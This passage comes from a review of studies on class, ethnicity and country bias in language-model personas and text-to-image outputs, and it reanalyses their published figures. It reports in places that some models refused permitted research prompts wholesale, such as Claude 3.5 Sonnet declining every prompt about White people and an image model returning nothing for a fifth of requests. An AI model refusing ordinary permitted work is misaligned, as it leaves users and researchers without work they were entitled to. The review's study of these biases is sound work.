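Here *n* is the number of personas, and *m* is one less than the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two attributes were unrelated. Suppose a model invents 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and makes 300 of the men and 200 of the women upper class. If gender and class were unrelated, the expected count would be 250 of each. For the model's counts, χ² is 26.7 and V, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 0.12.

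Cao and colleagues then rescaled V so that scores above 1 indicate a very strong association. This table shows the means of their published scores for the 12 models.

| Attribute | Association with class, mean | Lowest model | Highest model | Association with occupation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.96 | 0.70 (Ministral-3B) | 1.20 (Mistral Small) | 1.20 |
| Ethnicity | 0.66 | 0.53 (Ministral-3B) | 0.81 (GPT-3.5) | 1.09 |
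| Gender | 0.48 | 0.33 (Ministral-3B) | 0.60 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.98 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.40 | 0.28 (GPT-4) | 0.48 (Mistral Medium) | 0.87 |

Gender and sexual orientation affected a persona's type of job more than they affected its class. For example, 86 percent of the nurses GPT-5 generated were women, as were all of the nurses GPT-4.1 nano generated.

These scores don't show how many personas belong to each class. A model that made 90 percent of men and 90 percent of women upper class would score 0 for gender. A score of 0 for ethnicity isn't realistic, since class and ethnicity are related in most societies.

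GPT-5 tied attributes together more closely than the older GPT-4o did, with an average score of 0.95 against 0.68 over all 16 pairs, and Cao and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't reliably fairer. GPT-5 also tied class to names, ethnicity and sexual orientation more closely than GPT-4o did, but it tied class to gender less closely (0.40 against 0.54).

Some patterns appeared only when gender and sexual orientation were considered together. Six models, including GPT-5 and Mistral Medium, often made bisexual men lower class but spread gay and heterosexual men more evenly across classes. Most models usually made bisexual women middle class. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two other models tended to make lesbians middle class and gay men upper class, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did the reverse.

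No familiar stereotype explains why models would depict bisexual men as poor. A model may reuse the same few characters when it has to invent 20 diverse people, and these may happen to include a bisexual man with a low-paid job. Some models did repeat themselves. Mistral Medium produced 2,060 duplicate profiles in 10,000, though GPT-5 produced only three.

Cao and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid stereotypes and represent diversity, including in socioeconomic background. They tested whether the scores fell and found no significant improvement. The scores may even have risen, since all four p-values for class were above 0.7, and in a test for a fall, a p-value above 0.5 means that the average went up. The p-value for ethnicity and class was 0.975.

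### Why no single figure for class bias holds across models

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) tested four models that were their companies' flagships in August 2024 and are now out of date. They asked each model for a 200-word description of a person, then a list of the person's attributes, for which it had to choose lower, middle or upper class. The prompt either stated the person's group ("a Hispanic man") or gave only a first name. Each model received 50 prompts for each racial group.

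When the prompt stated race, the results differed sharply between models. Command R+ portrayed 90 percent of White people as upper class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet portrayed Black people as upper class more often than any other group, at 42 percent. Llama 3.1 70B portrayed nearly everyone as middle class, and GPT-4o mini portrayed no Black or Hispanic people as upper class.

The figures of 90 and 42 percent aren't comparable as evidence of opposite biases, because the two models have different defaults. Command R+ made 82 percent of people upper class when the prompt left race out, so stating that someone was White added only eight points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure rose by 34 points, from 8 percent without a stated race to 42 percent for Black people.

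Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every prompt about White people and every prompt about Black men, so the only Black people it described were 25 women. The 42 percent figure for upper-class Black people must include refusals in the total, because 42 percent of 25 isn't a whole number. That would make it 21 out of 50 prompts, so the model would have described 21 of the 25 women, or 84 percent, as upper class. Some of them may have been less wealthy than this suggests, because the researchers counted "upper-middle-class" as upper class.

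The results also depend on how the prompt indicates race. These are the percentages for GPT-4o mini, which refused nothing:

| Group | Race stated: upper / middle / lower | First name only: upper / middle / lower |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6 / 94 / 0 | 0 / 56 / 44 |
| Black | 0 / 86 / 14 | 6 / 44 / 50 |
| Hispanic | 0 / 62 / 38 | 0 / 54 / 46 |
| Asian | 12 / 88 / 0 | 0 / 72 / 28 |

GPT-4o mini described none of the White people as lower class when their race was stated, but 44 percent when it was indicated by names instead. The choice of names probably explains part of this difference. Wang and colleagues chose the names most specific to each group among babies born in New York City, and GPT-4o mini described 80 percent of the people with "White" names as Jewish. Two of the other models often made them rabbis. The names seem to represent one community in New York rather than White Americans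 in general.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a stereotype score for class, which measures how much the class mix differs between the groups a model treats most differently. When the group was stated, the score ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging these scores would hide how large the differences are and which groups they favour.

Class labels can also hide how narrowly a model depicts a group. When GPT-4o mini was told that a person was Black, it usually made the person middle class, but it chose community organiser as the occupation 64 percent of the time. When told that a person was Asian, it chose software engineer 92 percent of the time.

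### Class in stories

An earlier study looked at how a character's city affects the jobs and stories that models invent. For the SilverSpoon dataset, Singh, Keshari and colleagues (2024), in *Born With a Silver Spoon?*, gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, a person's name and an American city and asked them to guess the person's profession. The names were common ones for White, Black, Hispanic and Indian men and women, and the cities were the ten richest and ten poorest in the country. Averaged over the models, these were the shares of guesses that were high-income professions:

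| Names | Men, rich city | Men, poor city | Women, rich city | Women, poor city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 60.3% | 77.3% | 55.3% |
| Indian | 90.2% | 57.6% | 64.9% | 48.2% |
| Hispanic | 47.7% | 46.4% | 44.5% | 42.5% |
| Black | 38.7% | 41.3% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

Living in a rich city greatly improved the jobs generated for people with White and Indian names but made almost no difference for people with Black and Hispanic names. Singh and colleagues write that location affected women's jobs much more than men's, but their figures show that it affected men's jobs more among White and Indian names and had little effect on either sex among the others.

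The same models wrote stories of up to 500 words about people with these names in these cities. A program that scores emotional tone rated 52 percent of the stories about White men in rich cities as positive, compared with 16 percent of those about Hispanic women in poor cities. Tone is an indirect measure of how a story depicts class, since a story can describe hardship respectfully or be cheerful but condescending.

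Researchers can also state the class in the prompt and see what a model associates with it. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages, half about working-class families and half about wealthy ones. In stories from the small model Qwen3-8B, "market" and "diligent" were typical of working-class families, and "creative" and "garden" of wealthy ones. The prompts never specified a middle-class family or left class open, so the stories can't show which class the models would choose if it weren't specified.

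Shieh and colleagues noticed that some of their 2023 stories followed the same pattern as those in which an American helps a struggling foreigner, except that the two characters differed in class or occupation.

### Writing in the style of a class

Class also affects how people write. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, tested whether models can reproduce these differences. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube video captions from people they classified as having lower or upper socioeconomic status. They gave GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-30B the first 25 words of each text and had them write the rest. Then they compared the results with the originals on 94 features, such as word length, pronouns and sentence structure.

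One prompt asked only for a completion, another asked the model to match the style of the opening, and a third also stated the writer's socioeconomic status. Asking for the same style made little difference. The models used words of similar length for lower-status and upper-status writers unless the prompt stated the writer's status. When it did, all four models exaggerated the real difference in word length, using shorter words than the lower-status writers and longer words than the upper-status ones.

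Mistral and Qwen reversed some of the differences between real lower-status and upper-status writers. The real lower-status writers used more words that appear only once in a text, which Bassignana and colleagues think reflects slang and non-standard expressions. Both models gave these writers fewer such words when the prompt stated their status. They also wrote longer texts for upper-status writers, although the real upper-status posts were shorter. The researchers describe the results as often "approximation or caricature". The caricatures resemble those found in research on markedness.

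The way the researchers identified class makes these findings less certain. They found lower-status writers through discussions of poverty, benefits and frugality, and upper-status writers through hobbies such as golf and sailing. A frugal accountant could end up in the lower group and a caddie in the upper one, and a post about debt may differ in style from a post about golf regardless of who writes it. The two groups' writing was also very similar in difficulty. On one standard reading-difficulty scale, the lower-status Reddit posts scored 7.04 and the upper-status ones 7.18, a difference of about a seventh of a school year.

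The researchers also suggest that models adapt better to upper-status writing. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes only from Gemma and appeared only when the prompt included 80 words of the original post.

### Depicting a class and judging its members

*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how models judge working-class people, which is a separate matter from how they depict them. The researchers gave 13 models 240 questions that asked them to choose between people of two classes without enough information to do so. One question asks whom to hire for a job with important clients, based only on first impressions of the candidates' clothes. The researchers counted an answer as biased if it favoured a class or repeated a stereotype, and as unbiased if the model refused or objected to the question.

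Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 1 biased answer out of 240, and Mistral Small gave 81. The models gave biased answers to 25 percent of questions about lifestyle, 2 percent of those about education and 0.3 percent of those about crime. Much of the difference between companies comes from refusals, which made up more than 80 percent of answers from Anthropic's models and less than 20 percent of those from Mistral's. A model that refused every question could get a perfect score even if it gave every character in its stories a professional job.

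Kumar and colleagues found the highest rate of bias, 18.9 percent, in choices between upper-class and upper-middle-class people, who are next to each other on the social scale. The rate for choices between upper-class and working-class people was 10.6 percent. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that bias is greatest between classes far apart on the scale. Perhaps the rate was higher for the adjacent classes because models refuse less often when neither person is disadvantaged.

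A model that scores low on such questions may still show prejudice in other tasks. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, showed models 15 sentences in both Standard American English and African American English and asked whether the writer was a janitor or a software engineer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model with the best score in *SocioEval*, chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English versions but split the Standard American English versions almost evenly between the two jobs. The sample is tiny, and dialect signals race as well as class. But the prompt didn't name a class, so it wouldn't have triggered a safeguard that reacts to words like "working class".

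SilverSpoon also includes dilemmas in which a poor person takes some harsh action and the model chooses whether that person or someone else is in the wrong. Three annotators from rich families and three from poor ones answered the same questions. The rich group sided with the poor person in 47 percent of cases and the poor group in 36 percent. The model that Singh and colleagues call GPT-4 did so in 157 of 3,000 cases (5 percent), while the much smaller Yi-6B did so in 1,883 (63 percent).

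Singh and colleagues also calculated how often each model agreed with each group of annotators. GPT-4o mini agreed most with annotators from poor families, at 65 percent. A model that blamed the poor person every time would have agreed with those annotators 64 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of sympathy for the poor.

### Who decides which class a text shows

These studies rarely measure the same thing when they measure class.

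| Study | What stands for class | Who or what assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A class label in each persona | The audited model, then GPT-5 with a human check |
| Wang and colleagues | One of three classes listed in the prompt | The audited model, then a fixed set of rules |
| Bian and colleagues | Occupation | A language model with a human check |
| Singh and colleagues | High or low pay of a guessed profession | Official pay lists, with Claude Sonnet for other jobs |
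| Bassignana and colleagues | Topics and hobbies | A keyword search by the researchers |

Language models do much of this coding, and they may share the assumptions of the models being tested. For example, if GPT-5 tends to treat "comfortable" as middle class, it will probably do so when it invents a persona and when it classifies one. Human review helps only if the reviewers notice such assumptions, and their own class may affect what they notice.

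The SilverSpoon dilemmas suggest that annotators' class backgrounds affect their judgments. Agreement among annotators from the same background was 0.78 in one group and 0.79 in the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between the two groups it was 0.14. With only three people in each group, the gap could partly reflect individual differences, but it is a good reason for researchers to report who their annotators are. *SocioEval* had two researchers label each answer, but its published method doesn't report their class backgrounds.

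There is still little research on class. Cao and colleagues cite a keyword search of the main archive of language-processing research that found 4,140 papers on bias and stereotypes. Roughly 2,200 of them (54 percent) concerned gender and 1,100 (26 percent) concerned race. Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the same archive and found about 20 papers on socioeconomic status. The two searches used different terms, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

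Most work on class in language model output is also recent. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi, 2024) used a million English sentences to test older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 for links between demographic groups and wealth or poverty. It was the only earlier study of socioeconomic bias in language models that Singh and colleagues knew of when they wrote their paper.

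One reason for the neglect is that, as *Classist Tools* (2024) points out, socioeconomic background is harder to record than age or ethnicity. It takes more than one measurement and depends on the culture. Two personas labelled "middle class" might live in Lagos and Ohio on very different incomes, but every audit in the table above would count them as the same.

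## Which country an image shows when none is named, and how named cultures are drawn

To find out which country a model shows when the prompt doesn't name one, researchers ask people in different countries whether its pictures look like where they live, or compare the pictures with ones made from prompts that do name a country.

### Prompts that name no country

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated images reflected their own surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). The images showed ten common nouns, such as "house", "road" and "wedding", and came from versions of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion that are now long out of date.

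When the prompt named no country, the average score was 2.39, and only the United States (3.35) and India (3.24) scored above 3. Greece and Japan scored below 2. Americans and Canadians gave DALL-E 2's houses 3.95, while everyone else gave them 2.09.

India's second place may partly reflect generous raters, since people judged pictures only for their own country. Generous raters would give high scores whether or not the prompt named their country, so the difference between the two scores is a useful check. Naming the country raised the score by 0.19 points for the United States, 0.50 for India and 1.60 for Japan, which supports an American default and, more weakly, an Indian one. But South Africa's score also rose by only 0.51, to a low 3.25, so a small rise can instead mean that the models drew the named country badly.

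In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025; final version 2026), Seo, Choi and colleagues compared generated images with one another, using five open models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [schnell], HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. Their prompts covered China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, with eight categories (such as food, fashion and architecture) divided into 36 subcategories. Each prompt had a traditional version (such as "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic"), a modern version and a version with no era. Another set of prompts left out the country.

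The researchers converted every picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and sorted similar pictures into clusters. For each country, they calculated what share of its pictures fell into each cluster. They then compared the shares of two countries:

proximity = 2 × C × (1 − J) / (C + 1 − J)

C is the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares, and J is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical. Proximity is 1 for identical shares and 0 for countries with no clusters in common.

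Images from prompts naming the United States were closest to those from prompts naming no country, with an average similarity of 0.892 across the five models. China and Korea were the next closest pair at 0.888, followed by Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. In the published examples, the brides, chefs and farmers from the American prompts look almost the same as those from prompts without a country.

These scores aren't percentages of likeness. If one country's pictures are split 60, 30 and 10 percent between three clusters and another's are split 30, 30 and 40, their proximity is still a little under 0.85, even though the mixtures are quite different. The ranking is more informative than the score, but the United States was the only rich Western country in the study, so a default house that could equally be in Canada or Germany would have counted as American.

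Seo and colleagues also found that pictures looked modern when no country was named. They scored each picture by subtracting its similarity to a modern prototype of its category from its similarity to a traditional one, so a negative score means a modern look. Pictures with no named country averaged between −0.04 and −0.08, depending on the model, and American ones between −0.05 and −0.10. The other five countries stayed between −0.03 and 0.04. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals looked traditional for most countries but often looked modern for the United States and when no country was named.

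The method may exaggerate how modern the American pictures are. It compares every country's pictures with the same prototypes, and five of the six countries are in Asia or Africa, so an old New England farmhouse could score as modern because it looks nothing like an old house in Kenya or China. The published figures fit this explanation. In every model, American pictures were less like the traditional prototypes than any other country's, but in three of the five models they were also among the least like the modern ones. Pictures made with no country named were the most like the modern prototypes, or close to it, in every model, so their modern look seems to be real.

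### The leading commercial systems

That study did not include commercial systems. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They wrote 280 everyday prompts on 14 topics, including housing, work and policing. Each prompt had an English version that named no place and 31 versions that each named a place and were written in a language spoken there.

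The researchers mainly examined the revised prompts, the text that the image model receives. They measured how much the meaning of this text changed when the original prompt named a place. Naming the United States changed it least in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31, where 0 is no change), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and Germany. Naming Finland in Finnish-language prompts changed it most, by up to 0.47.

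This comparison includes other rich Western countries, and the default is still closest to the United States, though Britain is only slightly further away. The prompts that name no place are in English, which favors English-speaking countries. Part of the distance may also come from the place name appearing in the revised text.

Prompts whose revised text changed more also tended to produce images that changed more, with a correlation of 0.27 for DALL-E 3, 0.28 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.50 for Imagen 4. The American default persists in the revised text from which leading systems generate images, but the evidence that it persists in the images themselves is less direct. Repeating the 2023 rating study with current systems would settle whether it does.

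Other 2026 tests cover newer or rival products but don't isolate the country. *IMPLICIT-Bench* scored images from neutral prompts for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, higher than the much older Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22, although it matched the prompt in 99.6 percent of its images, compared with 77.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 3. Following prompts more accurately evidently doesn't remove stereotypes from details the prompts leave open. Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score, 3.16, but it returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, mostly about race, religion or profession, so its average leaves out many of the prompts most likely to produce stereotyped images.

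Companies' defaults can also differ. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), prompts such as "a person" produced mostly women with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and mostly men with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Despite this difference, both companies' systems revise prompts towards the same country.

Most participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) objected to a Western default, but some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs some default, as long as it isn't always Western.

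### Errors in pictures of named countries

When the prompt names a country, the errors are different. Seo and colleagues show examples from FLUX.1 [schnell] and HiDream-I1-Dev in which Chinese scenes look Japanese, Korean people wear clothes that aren't Korean, and Indian weddings have the wrong styling. Pictures of Kenya rely on wildlife, and some pictures of Nigeria show a safari, although Nigeria has large cities and little safari tourism. American pictures also contain mistakes in food and religious rituals.

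The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the errors and don't count how often each one occurs. The proximity scores offer some support, because they show that pictures of Kenya resemble pictures of Nigeria and that pictures of China resemble pictures of Korea. But real Chinese and Korean temples also have a lot in common, so it would take a comparison with photographs to show that the models make the two countries look more alike than they are. Japan wasn't one of the six countries, so the examples are the only evidence that the models mix Chinese and Japanese styles.

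To count the stock motifs in revised prompts, Urman and colleagues listed the words the rewriter added unusually often for each place. Egypt's included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "hieroglyph", and Mexico's included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". Finland's prompts mentioned snow, pine and birch even when the subject was advertising or politics. For the Swiss and Finnish contexts, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the prompts.

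Switzerland and Finland had the highest flattening scores, while Romania had one of the lowest, along with the United States and Germany, so a rich European country can evidently be flattened as easily as a poor one. These scores complicate the paper's closing discussion, which says models flatten mainly non-Western cultures.

The exact ranking depends on a questionable choice of average. The flattening score is the ordinary average of two numbers: the share of a place's added vocabulary that is distinctive, and the share of prompts that contain one of its top ten words. The researchers say that flattening requires both to be high, and that they chose an ordinary average to penalise places where only one is. But an ordinary average doesn't penalise imbalance. A place with 18 percent and 90 percent scores 0.54, ahead of a place with 45 percent on both. A geometric mean does penalise imbalance,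 and would reverse the order by giving 0.40 and 0.45. The Swiss and Finnish contexts have this kind of imbalance. Snow appears in nearly every Finnish prompt, which is still flattening in the ordinary sense, but the scores don't establish that Finland is flattened more than Egypt.

### Editing a picture towards a culture

A user who gets the wrong clothes or food can ask an image editor to fix them. Seo and colleagues tested this with editing models from the same five families:

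1. They started with a generated picture, which apparently showed the target country already.
2. They told the editor to "Change the image to represent" a particular subject in that country, such as a traditional wedding in Korea.
3. They gave the same instruction again for the edited picture, until it had gone through five edits.
4. Experts from the country saw the original and the results of the first, third and fifth edits side by side, in random order. They rated each from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the researchers averaged the two.

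There were 17 experts, three per country except India, which had two. The researchers also calculated CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches a prompt. This table averages their published changes over the six countries.

| Editor | Change in CLIPScore after five edits | Change in human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −0.7% | −3% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | +1.4% | −48% |
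| HiDream-E1.1 | +1.9% | −50% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | +3.3% | −49% |
| NextStep-1-Large-Edit | −2.9% | −54% |

Qwen-Image-Edit scores higher than Stable Diffusion on CLIPScore, even though its pictures lost half their human score and Stable Diffusion's lost almost none. In the examples from Qwen-Image-Edit, repeated edits to wedding pictures mostly changed the colours and ornaments, while details that fitted the country and period disappeared.

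It is harder to say how much of the loss is cultural, because the human score mixes cultural representation with image quality and the paper doesn't report the two separately for this experiment. Human scores fell by 54 percent for the United States, almost the same as for Nigeria (55 percent) and far more than for Kenya (17 percent). If the editors were mainly losing knowledge of less familiar cultures, scores for American pictures should have fallen less. Repeated editing probably damages pictures in general, including their cultural details. The figure for India is uncertain because the text gives an average fall of 49.5 percent, while the individual figures average 20 percent.

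In another test, image-editing models changed a picture of a plain green mannequin in five steps, adding a background, a sign in the local language, food, modern clothing and traditional accessories. The signs were often gibberish. Image quality was lowest for the accessories, which Seo and colleagues interpret as difficulty with fine cultural detail. But the accessories were always added last, after four other edits had already degraded the image.

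The researchers also used image-editing models to redo pictures in a national "style". Non-American versions often became drawings or paintings, while American ones stayed photographic. The wording may be part of the reason, since "Chinese style" can refer to a tradition of painting. The researchers also criticize the models for leaving people's skin colour and features unchanged, although the test's stated aim was to preserve each person's identity.

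### Why automatic scores miss the loss

CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and captions similar lists of numbers. CLIPScore measures how similar these lists are for a picture and its prompt. Captions of wedding photos rarely describe the cut of a sleeve, so CLIP had little chance to learn such details. Red cloth and a curved roof may be enough to match "traditional wedding in China", even if the clothes are Japanese. An edit that strengthens these broad cues can raise the score while the details get worse.

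Older models had this weakness too. When Basu and colleagues used CLIP to pick which of two pictures better represented a country, its choices matched those of human raters 52.4 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. But CLIP did rate pictures from prompts naming a country as fitting that country better than pictures from prompts without one.

Other standard measures fail in different ways. DreamSim estimates how different two pictures look to a person. By this measure, each edit changed the picture less than the one before, even as the experts grew unhappier with the results, so the shrinking changes could be mistaken for the editor settling on a good result. The Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive a picture is, did fall. It correlated with the human scores at 0.78, compared with 0.42 for CLIPScore, which is further evidence that much of what the experts disliked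 was visual damage. But it often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 when their ratings were close to 1.

Seo and colleagues built an alternative that looks up the subject on Wikipedia, has a language model write yes-or-no questions about it, and has a vision-language model answer them from the picture. This measure matched the experts' choice of best image 73.8 percent of the time and their choice of worst image 83.7 percent of the time. With four images, chance would give 25 percent. The worst image was probably easy to find in many cases, because the fifth edit was often badly degraded.

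Such a measure still needs a standard for what belongs in the picture. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a scorer to check whether details are plausible for the prompt and the culture, so more than one depiction can count as correct.

### Accuracy and variety

A model might draw sushi perfectly but draw it every time someone asks for Japanese food. *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy and variety separately with CUBE, a benchmark covering food, landmarks and art from eight countries. The models it tested are now outdated, but the distinction is still useful.

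The accuracy test used prompts naming 1,000 specific things, such as a dish or a temple, and three raters from the relevant country judged how well each picture matched its prompt. Imagen 2's pictures of food scored 3.4 out of 5 for the United States and 1.9 for Brazil. The raters often disagreed, especially in France and Turkey, so small differences between countries mean little.

To measure variety, the researchers used prompts that named only a category, such as tourist landmarks. They matched each picture to the real thing it most resembled, then calculated the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different items in a set. If four of eight pictures show American landmarks, two show Indian ones and two show Italian ones, the set has three countries but a Vendi score of about 2.8, because half the pictures are American. Eight food pictures from Imagen 2 covered the equivalent of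 4.7 countries, while eight art pictures from a model called Realistic Vision covered 1.8.

CUBE's final diversity score multiplies variety, measured by the Vendi score, by an automatic rating of image quality. The quality ratings averaged only 0.21 to 0.34, so even a model that never repeated a country or a dish would have scored about 0.34 at best. Kannen and colleagues take the low results, none above 0.24 out of 1, as a sign that the models need much improvement, but the Vendi scores alone give a fairer picture of the models' diversity.

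The researchers also found almost no correlation between accuracy and variety within a country (0.016 on average for Imagen 2) and concluded that improving one may not improve the other. That figure averages correlations of 0.44 for landmarks, −0.14 for food and −0.25 for art. Each is based on only eight countries, too few to reliably distinguish any of them from zero, so these data can't confirm the conclusion, though it may well be right.

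### Adding information to the prompt

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banku, a Ghanaian food it classes as a dumpling. The prompt "banku" produces a picture of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produces a man. Something like food appears only when the prompt also mentions that banku is a dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater thought it looked like a generic dumpling.

The CuRe benchmark tests whether image generators have learned the names of cultural items, using 300 items from 64 countries. If a model has learned what banku is, the name alone should produce roughly the same kind of picture as a prompt that explains it. If adding the category to the prompt changes the picture completely, the model probably hadn't learned the word. One score compares pictures made from an item's name with pictures made from its category. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, score 0.83 and banku scores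 0.49.

This score doesn't require photographs of the real item, so it is easy to use for little-known items. But a model that drew a generic dumpling for every kind of dumpling would score very well. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model can distinguish banku from pierogi, though a poor one can show that it doesn't recognize a word.

Rege and colleagues compared their scores with ratings that people from each country gave to pictures from FLUX.1 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Among other things, raters judged how likely someone would be to find such an image in their country. No automatic score in the comparison, including those that used real photographs, had a correlation above 0.28 with these answers. Each picture had only three raters, and their disagreements would lower the correlation for any score, but 0.28 is still low.

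Using a more capable judge didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, since replaced, had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 on the same question. Its written explanations show why relying on such a judge for culture is risky. One praised a picture of Chuseok, a Korean harvest festival, for Chinese details, and another praised a picture of an Iranian site for Egyptian details. A judge may also share the image model's errors. Rege and colleagues describe a related problem they call generative entanglement, in which a scorer overrates a model because both learned from the same data.

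General popularity also can't substitute for a measure of cultural representation. In Image Arena, where people choose between two pictures without being asked about culture, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat version 1.5 about 93 percent of the time. But raters in CuRe gave the newer model 2.99 out of 5 for cultural representation and the older one 2.72.

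## Wealth and poverty in generated images

A picture of a house, a car or a kitchen nearly always shows roughly how well off its owner is, even when the prompt mentions only a country. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) found that in 2022 Stable Diffusion produced a scene of poverty for "an Ethiopian man and his car", but not for an American man and his car. Adding the word "wealthy" to a prompt about an African man and his house didn't reliably remove the signs of poverty. The researchers deliberately looked for striking examples, arguing that these often alert people to a harm better than statistics do, so the paper can't show how common such pictures were.

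*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the pattern in 160,000 generated pictures. The prompts, such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria", covered 16 countries and ten things: a backyard, bag, car, chair, cooking pot, dog, house, plate of food, shopfront and stove. Four open models released before 2025 (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5 Large, and FLUX.1 [dev]) each made 250 pictures of each thing in each country.

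### How GeoDiv scores a picture

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, scored each picture from 1 to 5 on the affluence of the whole scene, from impoverished to luxurious, and on the maintenance of the main object, from severely damaged to excellent. A picture of a luxury sports car in Egypt scored 5 for affluence but 2 for maintenance because the bonnet was dusty. A picture of a clay pot on muddy ground in Nigeria scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance. A clay pot, like an earthen wall, may reflect local custom rather than poverty.

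The two scales also overlap. The definitions shown to human raters list decay and dirt as signs of low affluence and good upkeep as a sign of high affluence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.5, some of which must come from these definitions. The top of the affluence scale also includes "sleek, modern, or designer elements", so a rich family's traditional house could score lower because of its style.

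To check Gemini's scores, Basu, Singh and colleagues had people in 14 of the countries rate 40 pictures of their own country, with three ratings per picture. They found no participants in Nigeria or Turkey. The average correlation between Gemini's scores and the human ratings was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 would mean both put the pictures in the same order. The affluence correlation ranged from 0.62 in Egypt to 0.90 in Mexico.

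These correlations are good, but they don't validate comparisons between countries, because each covers only one country. If Gemini scored every Indian picture a point lower than Indian raters did, and every Japanese picture a point higher than Japanese raters did, both correlations could still be perfect, but the gap between the countries would be two points too wide. Comparing the average human and Gemini scores in each country would reveal such a shift.

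For variety, GeoDiv uses this formula:

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (number of possible answers − 1)

H is the entropy of the scores, the same measure of variety that Nguyen and colleagues applied to characters' roles. It is the negative of the sum of *p* × ln(*p*) across the levels, where *p* is the share of pictures at each level. If half the pictures score 2 for affluence and half score 3, H is ln(2), or about 0.69. Then exp(H) is 2, the number of levels in equal use, and the diversity is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25.

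Pictures split evenly between impoverished and luxurious homes would also score 0.25, because the formula ignores how far apart the levels are. A score of 1 would require equal numbers of pictures at all five levels, and people disagree about whether that should be the goal.

### Differences between countries and between models

Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked the poorest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Images of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked the richest, averaging 3.53 for affluence and 4.30 for maintenance. The difference in affluence is a little more than one step on the scale.

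The choice of model made an even bigger difference. Over all countries and objects, FLUX.1 averaged 3.82 for affluence and Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 2.41. The pictures of Nigerian houses show what this means in practice:

| Model | Affluence | Maintenance | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 | A run-down rural house |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2.18 | 3.81 | A well-kept house on bare earth |
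| FLUX.1 [dev] | 4.15 | 4.99 | A polished suburban house |

FLUX.1 generated much the same house for India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with several storeys, a porch and a neat lawn. The Nigerian image avoids the stereotype of African poverty, but it gives little idea of what houses in Nigeria look like. For comparison, the paper includes photographs of real Nigerian houses, which show rural, suburban and urban homes in varying condition.

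FLUX.1 also had the lowest overall diversity, at 0.32, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, mostly because nearly everything in its images was in excellent condition. Its diversity score for maintenance was 0.15, equivalent to using 1.6 levels equally often. For affluence, all four models scored about 0.35, or 2.4 levels.

Basu, Singh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much less polished than FLUX.1 and also had less variety in its objects (0.40 against 0.42) and backgrounds (0.28 against 0.32). These figures don't support their suggestion that FLUX.1 gives up visual variety for polish.

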